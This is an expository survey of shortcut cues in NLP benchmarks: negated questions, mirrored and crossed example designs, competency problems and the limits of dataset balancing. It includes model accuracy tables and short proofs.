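"Is it not correct that you were there?" is grammatically a negated question, but a lawyer who asks it expects the answer "yes". Such leading questions can cause errors for anyone who negates a benchmark automatically, because adding "not" may not change the expected answer.

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) found that language models answered negated questions less accurately than affirmative ones. They gave 29 models short inferences with words like "probably" and "might", such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They asked about each conclusion in several affirmative and negated forms. Across all the models, accuracy was between 67.6% and 71.4% for the affirmative forms, 58.4% for "Is it false that...?" and 29.2% for "Does it not follow that...?"

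To isolate the effect of the wording, they compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". The two versions have the same literal meaning and the same label. Accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not", and some of the better models showed far larger gaps:

| Model | Accuracy with "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy with "not correct" or "not valid" | "Yes" answers with prefix | "Yes" answers with "not" |
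|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6% | 26.3% | 37.2% | 51.2% |

Hasan and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous form confuses the models, but a confused model would score near 50%, far above Claude Sonnet 4.6's 17.5%. Claude apparently treated most of these questions as invitations to agree, as many English speakers would. If the labels followed that reading, its score would be about 82.5%, better than with the prefix. This explanation doesn't fit the result for "Is it not probable that...?", which can also be a leading question. Accuracy on it was 56.5%, about the same as with "incorrect".

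Word order also matters. "Isn't the ground wet?" suggests that it is, while "Is the ground not wet?" is easier to take literally. Gu and Chen used the second form, which may be one reason their models handled single negations so well.

A preference for one answer can also look like trouble with negation. When the question was affirmative, Qwen3 0.6B nearly always said "yes", so it got 99.7% of the valid inferences right but only 3.0% of the invalid ones. Hasan and colleagues therefore measure accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", and report the lower of the two. Always giving the same answer scores zero, and guessing scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models did better than guessing, and only ten did when the team left out the negated questions, so negation was not the main source of the preference. The team had turned off written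 reasoning wherever it could, so these results describe quick answers.

### "Not" as a cue for a false statement

In NegHalu, the negation is in the text that a model has to judge. Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, started with datasets for detecting hallucinations, which are statements that a source or the facts don't support. GPT-4o inserted one "not" into each statement so that true statements became false and false ones true. From the 6,257 negated texts, the team selected 1,950 whose wording and new label passed three further checks by GPT-4o, while keeping the labels reasonably balanced. They then read all 1,950 and corrected about 30.

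The next table shows how many hallucinated and faithful texts from one of these datasets, HaluEval, the models recognized before and after negation. There were 600 texts of each kind in both cases.

| Model | Hallucinated, before | Hallucinated, after | Faithful, before | Faithful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 408 | 504 | 289 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 398 | 422 | 443 | 186 |
| Mistral 7B | 413 | 578 | 427 | 39 |
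| Qwen3 4B | 410 | 467 | 191 | 37 |

Mistral's accuracy fell from 70% to 51% on the negated texts. If it had ignored the "not", it would have given the same answers as before and scored 30%. Instead it called almost every negated text a hallucination, which resembles the link between "not" and contradiction in SNLI. Even with worked examples and written reasoning, all four models stayed below 54% on these texts.

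The models are small and fairly old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. The new labels may also be questionable. If someone asks who painted the *Mona Lisa*, "It was not Michelangelo" is true but doesn't answer the question, so a model that marks it as a bad answer may still have interpreted it correctly.

### When negation makes the label wrong

A negated item is a fair test only if the negation applies to the right part of the sentence. Linguists call the part it applies to the negation's scope. "Ben must not pay" forbids payment, whereas "It is not the case that Ben must pay" leaves the choice to him. A program that inserts "not" after "must" produces the first sentence, but the label may require the second.

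Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna check all their negated prompts for grammar, ambiguity and scope, and dropped the 17.1% that failed. Nearly all of these had a problem with scope, and most of those contained "never", which adds a reference to time. For example, Calcutta was the capital of India until 1911, so it is a correct answer when the question uses "not" but a wrong one when it uses "never". The three human judges also found scope hard to assess, and all agreed on only 77% of the prompts. This matters less for Yoon and colleagues' results than it would for most tests, because they only counted whether the tested model repeated an answer that was certainly wrong.

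Another problem is that two opposites can both be false. If the soup is lukewarm, "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" are both false. Only a full negation, such as "The soup is not hot", has to be true whenever the original is false. Prefixes can hide this difference, because "unhappy" looks like the negation of "happy" even though a person can be neither.

The same problem arises in legal language. *LOGicalThought*, by Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), presents a system for reasoning about contracts, tax law, clinical trials and the rules of *Dungeons & Dragons*. To make its tests harder, the team had GPT-4o rewrite existing statements. One of its templates, "Negation Flip", adds a "shall not" and requires the opposite label. This is safe if a contract permits a company to share data and the new statement says that it shall not. But if the original statement says that the company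 *shall* share data, inverting the label would be a mistake, because the contract makes sharing optional and so contradicts both "shall share" and "shall not share".

Negating a claim doesn't change its label when the text lacks the information needed to judge it. If a text doesn't mention the weather, a reader can't judge either "it rained" or "it didn't rain." Gu and Chen therefore kept "cannot be determined" as the correct answer when they negated such questions. Neutral pairs in SNLI must likewise stay neutral when their hypotheses are negated.

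### Adding a double negation that keeps the label

A tester can check how a model handles negation by adding copies in which the negations cancel out, so that the label stays the same. *LOGicalThought* includes a template for this, "Negation Maintain", which has GPT-4o rewrite a statement with a double negation that preserves its meaning. The next table turns the earlier statements about Paris into questions, with the answers that three simple strategies would give:

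| Question | Correct | Ignore every negation | Reverse once if there is any negation | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that Paris is in France? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it false that Paris is in France? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it false that Paris is not in France? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is it true that Paris is in Japan? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Is it false that Paris is in Japan? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
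| Is it false that Paris is not in Japan? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A model that ignores negation gets both questions with one negation wrong and both questions with two negations right. A model that reverses its answer whenever a question contains negation does the opposite. The second model would get full marks on a test with only single negations, and the first would get full marks on a test with only double negations.

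Gu and Chen found that six of seven model settings did worse on double negations than on single ones. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, got both the base question and the reworded one right in 94.6% of families with a single negation and 84.6% of those with a double one. Models that ignored negation would have done better on the double negations, so these models evidently responded to the negations but sometimes miscounted them. Rewording alone is unlikely to explain the errors, given the results for the passive voice (98.7% for GPT-5.4-mini).

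The control has weaknesses. Double negations are harder to read, so a failure on one is weak evidence of a problem with ordinary negation. The two negatives also don't always cancel, since "not unhappy" can describe someone who is neither happy nor unhappy. Nananukul and colleagues audited 100 rewritten statements per benchmark by hand and found the wording and labels sound. They confirmed that the new statements were harder than the originals for two existing models, but mislabeled statements would also pass that check.

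The main results combine both kinds of rewriting in a single negation score, so a reader can't use the control to tell whether a model ignored the negations or miscounted them. Reporting the two scores separately would require no new data.

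## Which cues mirrored examples cancel and which survive

The mirrored examples for ARCT, FEVER and COPA all use two contexts and two texts, with each text right in exactly one context, although the tasks have little in common. In FEVER, the contexts are pieces of evidence, the texts are claims, and a claim is right if the evidence supports it.

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Right in context 1 | Right in context 2 |
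|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | Google is not a harmful monopoly. | Google is a harmful monopoly. | Rival search engines do not send users to Google. | Rival search engines all send users to Google. |
| FEVER | An entry calling Telemundo a Spanish-language network | An entry calling Telemundo an English-language network | Telemundo is a Spanish-language network. | Telemundo is an English-language network. |
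| COPA | The stain came out of the shirt. | The shirt did not have a hole anymore. | I bleached the shirt. | I patched the shirt. |

The COPA example comes from *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, and the FEVER example, shortened here, comes from Schuster and colleagues. Because of this shared design, one short proof covers every cue in the texts, including cues nobody has thought of.

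### Why a single-part cue gets half the answers right

Suppose a model gives each combination of a context c and a text t a score of the form

f(c) + g(t),

where f depends only on the context and g only on the text. In context c₁, the model picks t₁ over t₂ if

f(c₁) + g(t₁) > f(c₁) + g(t₂).

Subtracting f(c₁) from both sides leaves g(t₁) > g(t₂). Subtracting f(c₂) in context c₂ leaves the same condition, so the model picks the same text in both contexts. But t₁ is right only in c₁ and t₂ only in c₂, so the model gets exactly one member of the pair right. On ARCT's 444 pairs, it would get 444 of the 888 answers right.

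The proof holds however complicated g is. For example, g could depend on single words, long phrases, the length of the text, or whether the text is true. The proof also covers models that process the context but only add up separate contributions, such as the SVM for film reviews, which adds a weight for each word. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020) calls such models additive and gives a way to compute the closest additive version of a model that processes images and text. Comparing the original model with its additive version shows how much of the original's accuracy comes from combining image and text. On crossed pairs with two options, the additive version would always score 50%.

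The proof assumes that the two texts are worded identically in both contexts, since a small change in wording could change g. It also assumes that g(t₁) and g(t₂) are never equal. A model that guesses at random when they are equal still gets half the answers right on average, but it may get both or neither right in a particular pair. The same can happen if the options swap order between the two examples and the model favors the first one.

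A wrong label on a mirrored example lowers the score of a model that does the task properly. If 5% of the mirrored labels were wrong, a model that made no mistakes would score 97.5% on the originals and mirrored examples together. The additive model would still score 50%, as long as the recorded labels in each pair were opposite.

When the crossed pairs serve as training data, as in COPA, they discourage a preference for either text. Let d = g(t₁) − g(t₂). With the usual training loss, an additive model's total error on the pair is

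log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + log(1 + eᵈ),

which is smallest when d = 0. The proof doesn't apply to the scores on COPA's test set, however, because Kavumba and colleagues left that set as it was.

FEVER needs a slightly different argument because the model labels each pair separately instead of choosing between two claims. A model that sees only the claim gives it the same label with both pieces of evidence, so it gets exactly two of the four pairs right. An additive model that uses both texts can get three right. Suppose it gives the original claim 0 points, the new claim 2, the original evidence −1 and the new evidence 1, and answers "supported" if the total is above zero:

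| Claim | Evidence | Total | Answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | −1 | Refuted | Refuted |
| Original | New | 1 | Supported | Supported |
| New | Original | 1 | Supported | Supported |
| New | New | 3 | Supported | Refuted |

No additive model can get all four pairs right. The two refuted pairs together contain each text once, and so do the two supported pairs, so both sets have the same total score. Getting all four right would require that total to be below zero for one set and above zero for the other.

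A model could earn the points in this table by recognizing which texts annotators wrote for the test. If it answers "refuted" only when both texts look original, it gets three pairs right in each of the 140 groups built from a refuted pair and one in each of the 99 built from a supported pair. That is 519 of 956 pairs, or 54.3%, a small advantage that comes from the unequal numbers of groups.

The four statements about Paris used to test truth probes also have this structure, with "is" and "is not" as the contexts and the two countries as the texts. A probe that only added one number for "not" and another for the country could get at most three right. When a linear probe gets all four right, the activations must already combine the negation with the country.

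### Joint cues about negation

The proof doesn't apply to a rule that uses the context and the text together. Suppose we have 100 invented arguments, and in each, exactly one of the two warrants contains "not". In 70 of them, the word appears in either the claim or the correct warrant, but not both. For example, the claim might be that declawing cats should not be legal, and the correct warrant that most house cats face enemies. In the other 30, both contain the word or both lack it, as in the Google argument.

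Negating a claim adds or removes a "not". Inverting the label makes the other warrant correct, and since exactly one warrant contains "not", this also changes whether the correct warrant contains it. Because both changes happen together, they don't affect whether the claim and the correct warrant match in having or lacking a "not".

| Claim | Correct warrant | Originals | Mirrored | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
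| Without "not" | With "not" | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| With "not" | Without "not" | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| With "not" | With "not" | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Without "not" | Without "not" | 20 | 10 | 30 |

A model that always picks the warrant with "not" scores 60% on the originals, 40% on the mirrored arguments and 50% on both together, so mirroring cancels this cue. A model that picks the warrant that differs from the claim scores 70% on both the originals and the mirrored arguments, so this cue survives. This second model also gets both members right in 70 of the 100 pairs without using any knowledge of the subject matter.

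The rule applies only when exactly one warrant contains "not", as in 77% of ARCT's test examples. If it had the same 70% accuracy on those examples, a model that followed it and guessed on the rest would score 0.77 × 0.7 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 65.4%.

Rules of this kind may explain why a model that Niven and Kao trained on negated claims scored above chance. Mirroring alone doesn't change how often the joint rule about "not" holds, but it gives a model more reason to learn it. If nearly all the original claims lack "not", picking the warrant that differs from the claim in whether it contains "not" is almost the same as picking the warrant with "not". A model trained only on the original examples can learn this simpler rule, which fails on the mirrored test. When the training data includes mirrored examples, the simpler rule is useless but the joint rule still works.

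### Word overlap and similarity

Claims tend to share more words with evidence that supports them than with evidence that refutes them. Whether crossing cancels this cue depends on how the annotators wrote the new texts. Here are two of Schuster and colleagues' groups. The third column gives the number of words in each claim that also occur in the full evidence sentence, not counting "a" and "an":

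| Claim | Evidence | Shared words | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemundo is English-language | Calls it Spanish-language | 4 of 5 | Refuted |
| Telemundo is English-language | Calls it English-language | 5 of 5 | Supported |
| Telemundo is Spanish-language | Calls it Spanish-language | 5 of 5 | Supported |
| Telemundo is Spanish-language | Calls it English-language | 4 of 5 | Refuted |
| Aristotle spent time in Athens | He joined an academy there | 2 of 5 | Supported |
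| Aristotle spent time in Athens | He never visited | 2 of 5 | Refuted |
| Aristotle did not visit Athens | He never visited | 1 of 5 | Supported |
| Aristotle did not visit Athens | He joined an academy there | 1 of 5 | Refuted |

A model that answers "supported" when all of these words occur in the evidence, and "refuted" otherwise, would get all four Telemundo pairs right, because the annotator made the same substitution in the claim and the evidence. It would call all four Aristotle pairs refuted, which is right for two of them. If 40% of the groups were like the Telemundo group and 60% were like the Aristotle group, the model would score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%.

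The original FEVER data contains this cue. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (2022) reports an average overlap of 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted ones and 54% for those with too little information. These averages don't show how well a model could do with overlap alone, which also depends on how much individual claims vary. In VitaminC, where Schuster and colleagues kept this difference small, claims with too little information also overlap more with the evidence than in FEVER, so low overlap is a weaker cue for that label.

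More recent systems can make the same mistake. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) reports that a system called ClaimTrace wrongly accepted a claim about a football match, and attributes the error to matching phrases. One error doesn't show how common the problem is, but the paper lists it as an example of a wider overlap bias in claims on general subjects.

COPA has a similar joint cue, because the correct option is often closer in meaning to the premise. Han and Wang found that a program that measures text similarity chose correctly 66.8% of the time, while their fine-tuned BERT scored 69.5%. They then added a third option to each question. In one version it was a random wrong option from another question, and in the other it was the premise itself, which has the highest possible similarity but can't be its own cause or effect. The table shows how many points lower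 the models scored with the premise than with the random option.

| Model | After original training | After balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.6 | 50.3 |
| RoBERTa | 16.6 | 19.9 |
| ALBERT | 14.7 | 25.2 |
| DeBERTa | 12.9 | 12.2 |

BERT did worst, scoring only 11.6% with the premise as an option. A much older system that used statistics about causes and effects did no worse with the premise than with the random option. Repeating the premise as an option is unusual, so these drops probably exaggerate how much similarity matters on ordinary questions. But three of the four models were more easily misled after training on the mirrored questions. They seem to have relied more on similarity once balancing the options removed another shortcut.

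### The six uses side by side

| Use | Held fixed | Changed | Cues that cancel | Cues that can remain | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | Reason and both warrants | Claim, by negation | Any in the warrants or the reason | Whether claim and warrant match on "not" | Testing |
| FEVER | Each claim and each piece of evidence | How they are paired | Any in the claim alone | Word overlap | Testing, later also training |
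| COPA | Both options | Premise, by writing a new one | Any in the options | Similarity of premise and option | Training |
| Film reviews and SNLI pairs | Most of the text | The words that decide the label | Words that editors leave alone | Editors' habits | Training and testing |
| Truth probes | City and country | "Not" added | Association of city and country | Common belief | Training and testing |
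| Negated questions | Rest of the question | "Not" added | Giving the usual answer regardless of "not" | Changing the answer at any "not" | Mostly testing |

In the last two rows, the cues cancel only if the tester scores the original and negated versions together.

The row about film reviews and SNLI differs most from the others. An edited review has no second text that stays fixed while the context changes, so the proof covers only the words the editor left unchanged.

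### Competency problems

It would be useful to have a standard for a whole dataset, including ones that nobody has built from crossed pairs. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose one. (Gardner also led the work on contrast sets.) They describe each example by features that are either present or absent, such as the word "amazing". With two labels, a task is a competency problem if

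P(label | feature) = 1/2

for every single feature. Their reasoning is that a competent reader would not judge a review from "amazing" alone, because the word could follow "not" or be sarcastic. They therefore call every correlation between a single word and a label spurious, even if it reflects how people really write. They accept that such correlations help a system that only has to classify reviews, but not a test of whether it understands them.

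To show how people introduce cues, they imagine an annotator who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever an example contains "amazing" and is negative, the annotator rejects it with probability r and draws again. Suppose the source offers 100 positive and 100 negative examples with the word. All the positive ones survive, along with 100(1 − r) negative ones, so the share that are positive is

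100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

This share is one half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5, and when r = 1 every review containing the word is positive. Gardner and colleagues offer the model only as a rough description of the outcome, not as a literal account of how annotators work. In this model, collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the share stays at 1/(2 − r) and only the uncertainty around it shrinks.

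More data does make a weak cue easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues use a standard z-test, which measures how far a share is from the expected one in units of the variation that chance would produce. If a word occurs n times and a share p̂ of its occurrences have a particular label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share expected without a cue. Applied to productivity, with p₀ = 0.5, the test gives these results for words from earlier sections:

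| Word | Productivity | Applicable examples | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not", ARCT training set | 0.65 | 799 | 8.5 |
| "Not", ARCT test set | 0.52 | 342 | 0.7 |
| "A", COPA training set | 0.575 | 106 | 1.6 |

A z-score above about 2 would be suspicious for a single word, but SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and hundreds of them would exceed 2 by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which raises the threshold to about 5. By that standard, "not" is still clearly a cue in ARCT's training set, but "a" doesn't qualify as one in COPA.

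Many words in SNLI exceeded the threshold, including some that earlier word lists had missed. The words with the highest z for the "neutral" label were "for" and "to", which are only weakly associated with it but occur very often. To test whether models respond to such words, Gardner and colleagues gave a trained ALBERT model single words with nothing else in the premise or hypothesis. The average probability of the associated label was 7.9 to 14.7 points higher for words with a high z than for words with a low z. They note that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

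The test can also guide the writing of a dataset. *Jamp* (2023) built a set of Japanese inference problems about time from templates, and changed the templates and vocabulary when a word was too closely tied to one label. In the finished set, "Vita" was the only word still clearly tied too closely to one label.

### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner and colleagues recommend that edits change the label about half the time. This seems to conflict with mirroring, where they always change it.

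Their analysis uses two quantities for each word. The edit sensitivity s is how often the label has changed, among edited texts that contain the word. The other quantity, e, is how often the word is new to the text, again among edited texts that contain it. For a word that editors only ever leave in place, e = 0, and the share of edited texts with the favored label is

(1 − rs) / (2 − r).

The next table uses r = 0.5. The last column adds the original texts in equal number.

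| Sensitivity s | Edited texts alone | Originals and edited texts together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

If the edited texts are used alone, changing the label half the time removes the cue, and always changing it reverses the cue. If they are used alongside the originals, always changing the label removes the cue, and changing it half the time leaves part of the cue in place. So the recommendation to change half the labels doesn't conflict with mirroring, because it applies only to edited texts used alone.

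The full formula also gives one half when r = 0, which means there was no cue to begin with, and when e = 1, which would require editors to add a word to every text that lacks it. Gardner and colleagues dismiss the second case as impractical.

The formula fits the results from two of the contrast sets. In BoolQ, where editors changed yes-or-no questions about a text, the median sensitivity across words was 0.429. Many words in the original questions were associated with the answer "yes", but almost none in the edited questions were associated with either answer more than chance would explain. In the IMDb reviews, where every edit changed the label, the sensitivity was 1.00 for every word, and the edited reviews had about as many strong cues as the originals. The BoolQ result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the z-test can miss moderate cues in a contrast set of only a few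 hundred examples.

The formula also assumes that the features, edits and label changes are independent. Gardner and colleagues say that no human editing will satisfy this assumption, and they treat the result as a guideline. An editor who inserts "not" mainly when making a contradiction violates the assumption and can create a new cue, even if exactly half of all edits change the label. Joshi and He found that this happened in the edited SNLI pairs, where negation became a stronger sign of contradiction.

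### How far balancing can go

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that removing single-word cues is not enough. Their example is a training set with four short reviews:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set qualifies as a competency problem. A model could still memorize the four phrases without learning what "not" does. It would then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it could only guess at "good" alone.

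The four reviews are a crossed design, with "very" and "not" as the contexts and "good" and "bad" as the texts. An additive model can't label all four correctly, but a model that memorizes the combinations can, so labeling a crossed training set correctly doesn't prove that a model has learned a general rule.

One could try to balance the combinations too. Schwartz and Stanovsky show where this leads with the XOR function, which gives 1 if two digits differ and 0 if they are the same:

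| Original input | Label | Added input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

In the original half, neither digit predicts the label alone, but the two together determine it. Adding the other half makes each pair of digits occur once with each label, so XOR no longer fits the data. A model could still learn that the star reverses the answer. Balancing removes the signal completely only if it covers every combination up to the length of the longest text, because every complete text is then equally likely to have either label.

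This argument also limits what mirrored examples can do. In a crossed design, the right answer is an XOR function because it depends on whether the context and the text belong together. The evidence a model needs to do the task properly is therefore in the combination of context and text, as the joint cues are. A benchmark builder can balance one known joint cue, for instance by rewording some warrants so that they no longer contain "not", but balancing every combination would also remove the evidence needed for the task.

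Balancing simple features can even strengthen more complex ones. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) showed this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* by reweighting existing examples, much as Schuster and colleagues did for FEVER. They tried to make thousands of words uninformative at once. The table shows how far the average word or word pair was from a balanced distribution of labels, where 0 is perfect balance. QNLI tests whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP tests whether two questions mean the same thing.

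| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

After reweighting, single words became less informative in all three datasets, but word pairs became more informative. In a fourth dataset, MultiNLI, even single words became more informative. RoBERTa models trained on the reweighted SNLI and QQP data still did significantly better on examples where a word appeared with its usual label than on those where it appeared with an unusual one. The evidence for this gap was weaker than before reweighting, but still very strong.

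One reason may be a lack of variety. In SNLI's training set, "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. To balance the word by itself, each of those 13 would have to count about 364 times as much as a contradiction, and the model would still train on only 13 different texts.

Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to remove such biases from models. Their result applies less to crossed pairs than to reweighting, because when both texts appear unchanged in both contexts, every word, word pair and longer phrase inside them cancels. The only cues that crossing can leave or strengthen are those that connect the two parts.

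### Knowledge worth keeping

Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether a perfectly balanced training set would be desirable. People rarely state everything a reader needs, so understanding often depends on sensible defaults. Someone who asks who the US president is, without mentioning a year or a television series, wants to know who holds the office now. People are usually happy to receive a gift, though a particular person may not be. Training data in which these defaults hold only half the time would teach a model to ignore them. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think a model should unlearn.

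This is a better argument against balancing training data than against balancing a test. A fact-checking model should know that Magic Johnson played for the Lakers but follow the evidence when it contradicts that. A crossed test checks whether it does, without removing the knowledge from the model. Even in training, balancing the answers doesn't have to remove a default if the contexts are informative enough. The mirrored COPA questions make "she was nervous" correct half the time, but a model can still learn from them that nervous people tremble.

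As alternatives, Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest using training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and building models that can decline to answer. They gave RoBERTa a sentence saying that a film had turned out different from what the writer expected, "to my great surprise". The surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant, but the model, which could only answer "positive" or "negative", answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence.

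They also recommended using few or no training examples from the task itself, which is now the usual way to test language models. This keeps a model from learning cues from the benchmark's training set, but the test set can still contain them. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features predict the answers in benchmarks used for large language models.

### Informative words and irrelevant words

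Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to the standard itself. A word being informative about the label does not imply that changing the word can change the label, or vice versa.

Eisenstein shows this with sentences that have three parts: a food, "is" or "isn't", and an adjective. Half of them are positive. A number α between −1 and 1 says how much more often people praise pizza than sushi, so that

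P(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2.

With α = 0.4, a sentence about pizza is positive 70% of the time. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change whether the sentence is positive, so a model should not use the word as a cue. The cue would also fail on sentences written by people who prefer sushi.

Two other numbers describe how people express opinions. Let β₊ be the share of positive sentences that use "is great" rather than "isn't disappointing", and β₋ the share of negative sentences that use "is disappointing" rather than "isn't great".

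| Part of the sentence | Condition for being uninformative |
|---|---|
| Food | α = 0 |
| "Is" or "isn't" | β₊ = β₋ |
| Adjective | β₊ = 1 − β₋ |
| All three | α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = 1/2 |

The last row would hold only if people said "isn't disappointing" as often as "is great". More realistic values might be β₊ = 0.95 and β₋ = 0.8. With these values, a sentence containing "isn't" is negative 80% of the time and one containing "great" is positive 83% of the time, even if the sentences were collected without mistakes or bias. Even when all three parts are uninformative, adding "not" still reverses the meaning.

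Eisenstein concludes that almost any real dataset will violate the standard, and that telling which violations matter takes knowledge of the task. The violations to remove come from words like "pizza" that predict the label but don't affect it. These words would be hard to find by statistics alone, but mirroring relies on a human editor's judgment about which words decide the label. When an editor changes "the pizza was amazing" to "the pizza was greasy", "pizza" occurs once with each label, which sets α to zero for that pair.

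"Not" is harder to classify because it is a cue in many benchmarks but also affects what a sentence means. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes such features with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in an example would change the example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the first example's label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" and high word overlap are often necessary for a label but rarely sufficient.

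Joshi and colleagues found that balancing labels works differently for irrelevant features than for features such as word overlap. They added "!!" to some MultiNLI examples and balanced the labels. They then trained RoBERTa only on examples with the marks or only on examples without them, and tested it on both. Its accuracy hardly varied. When they did the same with high and low word overlap, a model trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, although overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. The two groups require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may only require knowing that "whole" and "entire" mean the same, while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

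This also makes it difficult to test whether a model relies on overlap. One test, HANS, holds overlap constant and varies the label. Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so something else has to change to make the label different. On high-overlap examples without entailment, RoBERTa scored 56.2% in HANS and 93.6% in MultiNLI, while BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. Overlap is high in both sets of examples, so it can't explain gaps this large by itself. HANS also requires a model to understand constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice in "The senators were helped by the managers".

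## What a score on a mirrored test shows about understanding

Niven and Kao concluded from their mirrored test that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their reasoning can be set out in three steps:

1. BERT scored about 50% on the mirrored test.
2. A model that had learned anything about argument comprehension would have scored higher.
3. So BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension.

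The score is reliable, since reruns of the experiments reproduced it. The assumption that any learning would have shown in the score is weaker.

### An ability that cues can hide

BERT had trained on arguments in which cues in the warrants often indicated the answer. It may also have learned a little about arguments but given the cues more weight. Suppose that in the Google example, a cue adds 2 points to warrant A in both versions, and a weak grasp of the argument adds 1 point to whichever warrant is correct.

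| Version | Correct warrant | Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 3 | 0 | A | 95% |
| Mirrored | B | 2 | 1 | A | 73% |

This model picks A both times, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as a model that ignores the claim. But it is less confident in A when A is wrong, while a model that ignored the claim would give A the same probability in both versions. *DecisionPivot* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions, has a measure that counts the yes-or-no pairs in which a model gives "yes" a higher probability for the example where "yes" is correct, even if it answers one of the two wrongly. Niven and Kao reported only accuracy, so their results can't show whether BERT's confidence shifted in this way.

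Animal psychologists have mistaken a failed test for a missing ability. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, describe early studies of whether dogs can track hidden objects. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly at finding the reward, and researchers concluded that they could not track hidden objects. Later work found that the container distracted them, and other kinds of test now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

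The warrant cues may have interfered with BERT's performance, as the container distracted the dogs. Training on data without such cues would test this. BERT scored above chance after training on negated claims, but joint cues could explain that result. BERT may also have processed the negated claims incorrectly, which would be a different failure from not following the argument.

### Comparing the best of 20 runs

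Niven and Kao also argued that cues account for all of BERT's performance on the original test, but they compared only the best of 20 runs in each set-up. A best score depends on how much the runs vary as well as on how good a typical run is.

*How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) shows how much luck can contribute to a score. On a test of 273 two-option questions, a random guesser has a 4% chance of scoring above 55%. With ten random guessers, the chance that at least one scores above 55% is 37%.

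BERT's scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5 points given the warrants alone and 10 points with the reason added. When the reason was added, the best score rose even though the average fell from 65.6% to 60.0%.

Niven and Kao's two simpler models are easier to compare across inputs, because their scores varied by only about 2 points between runs. A model that averages word representations scored 56.4% on average with the full input and 56.7% with the warrants alone. A Bi-LSTM averaged 55.2% and 55.0%. These models evidently gained nothing from the claim and the reason. BERT averaged 67.1% with the full input and 65.6% with the warrants alone, but the five failed runs lowered the first average. Without them it was 71.6%, so BERT may have made some use of the rest of the argument.

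### Models that could ignore the context

Even if a model that sees only the warrants had scored the same as a model that sees everything, this would not have proved that the second model relied only on the cues, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. Someone who learns a task from examples with the context removed can learn only the cues, but the same person may learn to do the task properly from complete examples, even though the cues are still there.

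They tested this with RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and on a related dataset in which an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if a man is sitting in a restaurant, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI and 65% on the related dataset when given only part of the input, compared with 91% and 82% when given all of it.

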